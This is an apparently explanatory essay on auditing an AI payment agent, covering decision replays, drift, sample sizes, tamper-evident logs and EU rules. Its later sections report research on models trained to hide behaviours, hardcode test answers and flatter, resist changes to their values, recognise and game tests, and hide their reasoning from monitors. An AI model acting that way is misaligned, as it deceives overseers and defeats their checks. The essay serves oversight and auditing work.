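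To replay a decision, the auditor gives the same model the same context and the logged results of its tool calls, with the payment tool disconnected. The model may decide differently each time, as it did in the test of version 1.1, so the auditor should replay each decision several times. If the agent asks the manager about a missing delivery note in nine replays out of ten but paid in the real run, the payment was probably a rare lapse. If it pays in all ten, the company can expect more such payments. The auditor can't replay decisions once the provider withdraws the model.

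When a decision breaks a rule, the auditor should check what was in the agent's context at that moment. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from later contexts, from binding drift, in which the goal and the thing it refers to are both present but the model fails to connect them. An overall drift score doesn't separate the two, and they need different repairs. If compaction removed R7, which tells the agent to ask when data is missing, an engineer can pin the rule. If R7 was in context and the agent paid anyway, pinning won't help, and the company needs a different model or a check in code.

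For the last step, the auditor could try the following changes.

| Change in the test | Expected effect on the agent's proposals |
|---|---|
| Lower R2 from €8,000 to €3,000 | No more payments above €3,000 |
| Reword R6 to put the smallest invoices first | A different order in weeks when money runs short |
| Delete R7 | Fewer questions about missing data |
| Swap two suppliers' names and leave the record alone | None |

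The auditor has to look at the payments the agent proposes rather than the ones the payment system allows, because with the lower limit in force, code would block a payment of €6,200 whatever the agent was trying to do. If the agent keeps proposing such payments, the text of R2 isn't guiding it and only the code is enforcing the limit. The swapped names are a control. If swapping them changes who gets paid first, the agent is responding to something that isn't in the record.

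The auditor should run these tests in fresh sessions and in the middle of long ones, because an agent that follows a new record in a fresh session may ignore it after weeks of working under the old one.

### How many runs to check

If a fraction p of runs fail, the chance that n runs chosen at random are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the auditor needs enough clean runs to bring this chance below 5% when p is 0.01:

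0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The auditor therefore needs 299 clean runs. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to support a 1% limit on the failure rate from 299 to 473. If the auditor recognises only 80% of failures, 373 runs with no detected failures are needed.

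Version 1.1 is in force for only about 240 runs, counting each payment as one. Even if the auditor checks all 240 and finds no mistakes, that only puts the mistake rate for similar future payments below about 1.2%. The auditor can make up the shortfall by replaying older invoices, but the engineer already tested version 1.1 on them before release, so they are less likely to reveal anything new.

The auditor also learns little about rare situations from a random sample. New bank details held up 8 of the 480 invoices in that test, so a sample of 299 would include about five of them. Five clean results only show that the failure rate on such invoices is probably below 45%. Code enforces R4, the ban on paying these suppliers, so this gap isn't serious. R7 still needs invented cases, because no past invoice had missing data.

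The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If the agent misreads one invoice from a supplier, it will probably misread that supplier's other invoices too, and a sample that leaves out that supplier will understate the failure rate.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An audit is only as good as the log, and an employee who wants to hide a payment may be able to edit it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash that also covers the one before:

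hashᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ hashᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 120, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. A person who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its accountants, every evening. Anyone can then detect later changes to the entries this hash covers.

The chain can't reveal actions that the program never logged. The auditor has to find those by comparing the log with records that the agent's company doesn't control, such as the bank statement. If the bank lists 241 payments and the log lists 240, one payment bypassed the logging program.

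*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes a standard format for the entries. SCITT is a specification for append-only logs of signed statements. The draft was last revised on 24 November 2026 and, like the individual drafts on signing, is not an adopted standard. A capsule describes one action, the checks that code ran on it, the outcome and whether a person made the decision. Sensitive details appear only as hashes.

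The program must create a capsule for every outcome, including refusals, errors and timeouts. Mih argues that a log of successes alone "cannot prove its gates ever fired". If the check for R4 stopped working on 1 March and the payment system let every payment through, a log of completed payments would look the same as one from a month in which no supplier changed banks. If the program also logged refusals, the auditor could see that R4 had gone from blocking about three payments a month to blocking none, and could ask why.

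Errors matter because a payment can go through without the bank's reply arriving, and an agent that retries may then pay twice. The August version of the draft has five states for an action's effect: planned, dispatched, confirmed, failed and reverted. A program may mark a payment "confirmed" only if it also records a hash of the bank's reply. It may mark a decision as a person's only if a person made it, so it can't present an automatic approval as the director's. Mih also recommends a new identifier whenever the model or policy changes, which would let the auditor separate payments made under version 1.1 from earlier ones.

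Mih acknowledges that tamper evidence doesn't show that the program was honest when it wrote the entry. Even an honest program will log a payment as confirmed when it never happened if an attacker forges the bank's reply. The log is also permanent, so nobody can remove a person's name from it later. Hashing a short account number doesn't protect it, since anyone can hash all the possible numbers and look for a match. Mih therefore bars all personal identifiers from capsules.

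Gupta tested the auditing programs described earlier on a similar log of signed receipts, but the results are hard to use because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, the design detected problems 12.4% faster than ordinary log monitoring, but the detection times in the table, 11.9 and 21.8 seconds, amount to a 45% reduction. The false-alarm rate is below 7% in the text and 9% in the table.

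Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it goes on the market. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 12 doesn't require tamper evidence or a version number for the objective, although a version number would make it much easier to notice a substantial modification.

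### Goals that come from training

Both audits start from a text, but training shapes a model's behaviour before the model reads any prompt, and this is the most serious objection to the whole approach. Arike and colleagues studied only goals set in prompts, but they cite earlier work in which models tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. A company can version and sign R1 to R7, but whatever the model learned to pursue is in its weights, which the company usually can't inspect. The agent might follow the record in every audited run because doing so happens to suit a learned goal, then stop following the record when circumstances change.

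Researchers can measure how well they detect hidden behaviours by training models to have them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and also trained them not to confess. For example, some models hardcode the answers to impossible programming tests and present them as real solutions, and others give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

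The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% using the best tool, which had a second model write many different texts for the target model to continue and gave the investigator all the results. Tools that read a model's internal activity did less well than this, and several were no better than chat. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

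A company auditing its own agent would have a harder task in some respects, because it wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and nobody would tell it whether its guesses were right. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that emerge gradually in training. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might find more.

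A newer method turns a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing, into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words. The better the reconstruction, the more the description must have captured about the activation.

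Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditing agent identified the motivation in only 12% to 15% of attempts using the paper's method, and in less than 3% using other tools.

The descriptions can also be wrong, sometimes mentioning details that aren't in the text the model was reading, though the general theme is usually right. People can check such details against the text, but they have nothing to check a description of the model's beliefs against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the descriptions vary as expected, and found that they do. For instance, the descriptions mention suspicion of a test less often when the researchers make the test more realistic.

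The descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test in 16% of runs of a safety test on destructive coding actions, though it never wrote this down, and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. In real conversations the figure was below 1%. This is a problem for the invoice agent's auditor too, because if the agent recognises a replay as a test, it may behave better than it does with real money. The auditor should make replays look as much like ordinary work as possible and give more weight to the log of real payments.

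Reading the agent's written reasoning may help less than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes methods that examine a model's internals more important, but a company that rents a model normally can't see its activations, so it has to rely on the developer's audits or use a model with open weights. Developers don't expect to understand models fully soon either. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from that goal and towards tools that help with safety sooner, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report a similar change in their team at Google DeepMind.

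### Why a fixed record still helps

Supporters of a controlled record can accept all of this and still argue that nobody can detect a mismatch without something fixed to compare behaviour with. Arike and colleagues could score drift only because the assigned goal stayed the same while the agent's trades changed. If the goal had existed only in a summary that the agent kept rewriting, a fund full of polluting companies might have matched the latest summary.

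The reply is convincing for specific rules. If the agent proposes a payment of €9,000, the auditor can tell from one log entry that it isn't following R2, whether the cause is a lost instruction, a copied habit or something from training. The auditor can report the mismatch and the company can stop the agent before anyone knows the reason.

It is weaker for R6, which lets the agent judge which suppliers a delay would hurt most. A model that had learned to favour well-known brands could pay them first whenever money ran short, and give a plausible reason each time. Such choices arise only about once a month, so the preference might not show in the live log for years.

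Swapping names could reveal it much sooner. The auditor prepares 100 pairs of similar invoices, randomly assigns a famous name to one invoice in each pair and an unknown name to the other, and has the agent choose which to pay first. If the names made no difference, the agent would choose the famous name about half the time, and the chance of it doing so 70 or more times would be about 1 in 25,000. Such a result would show that the agent was pursuing something R6 doesn't ask for, but not where the preference came from. An agent that recognised the test and hid its preference would still pass.
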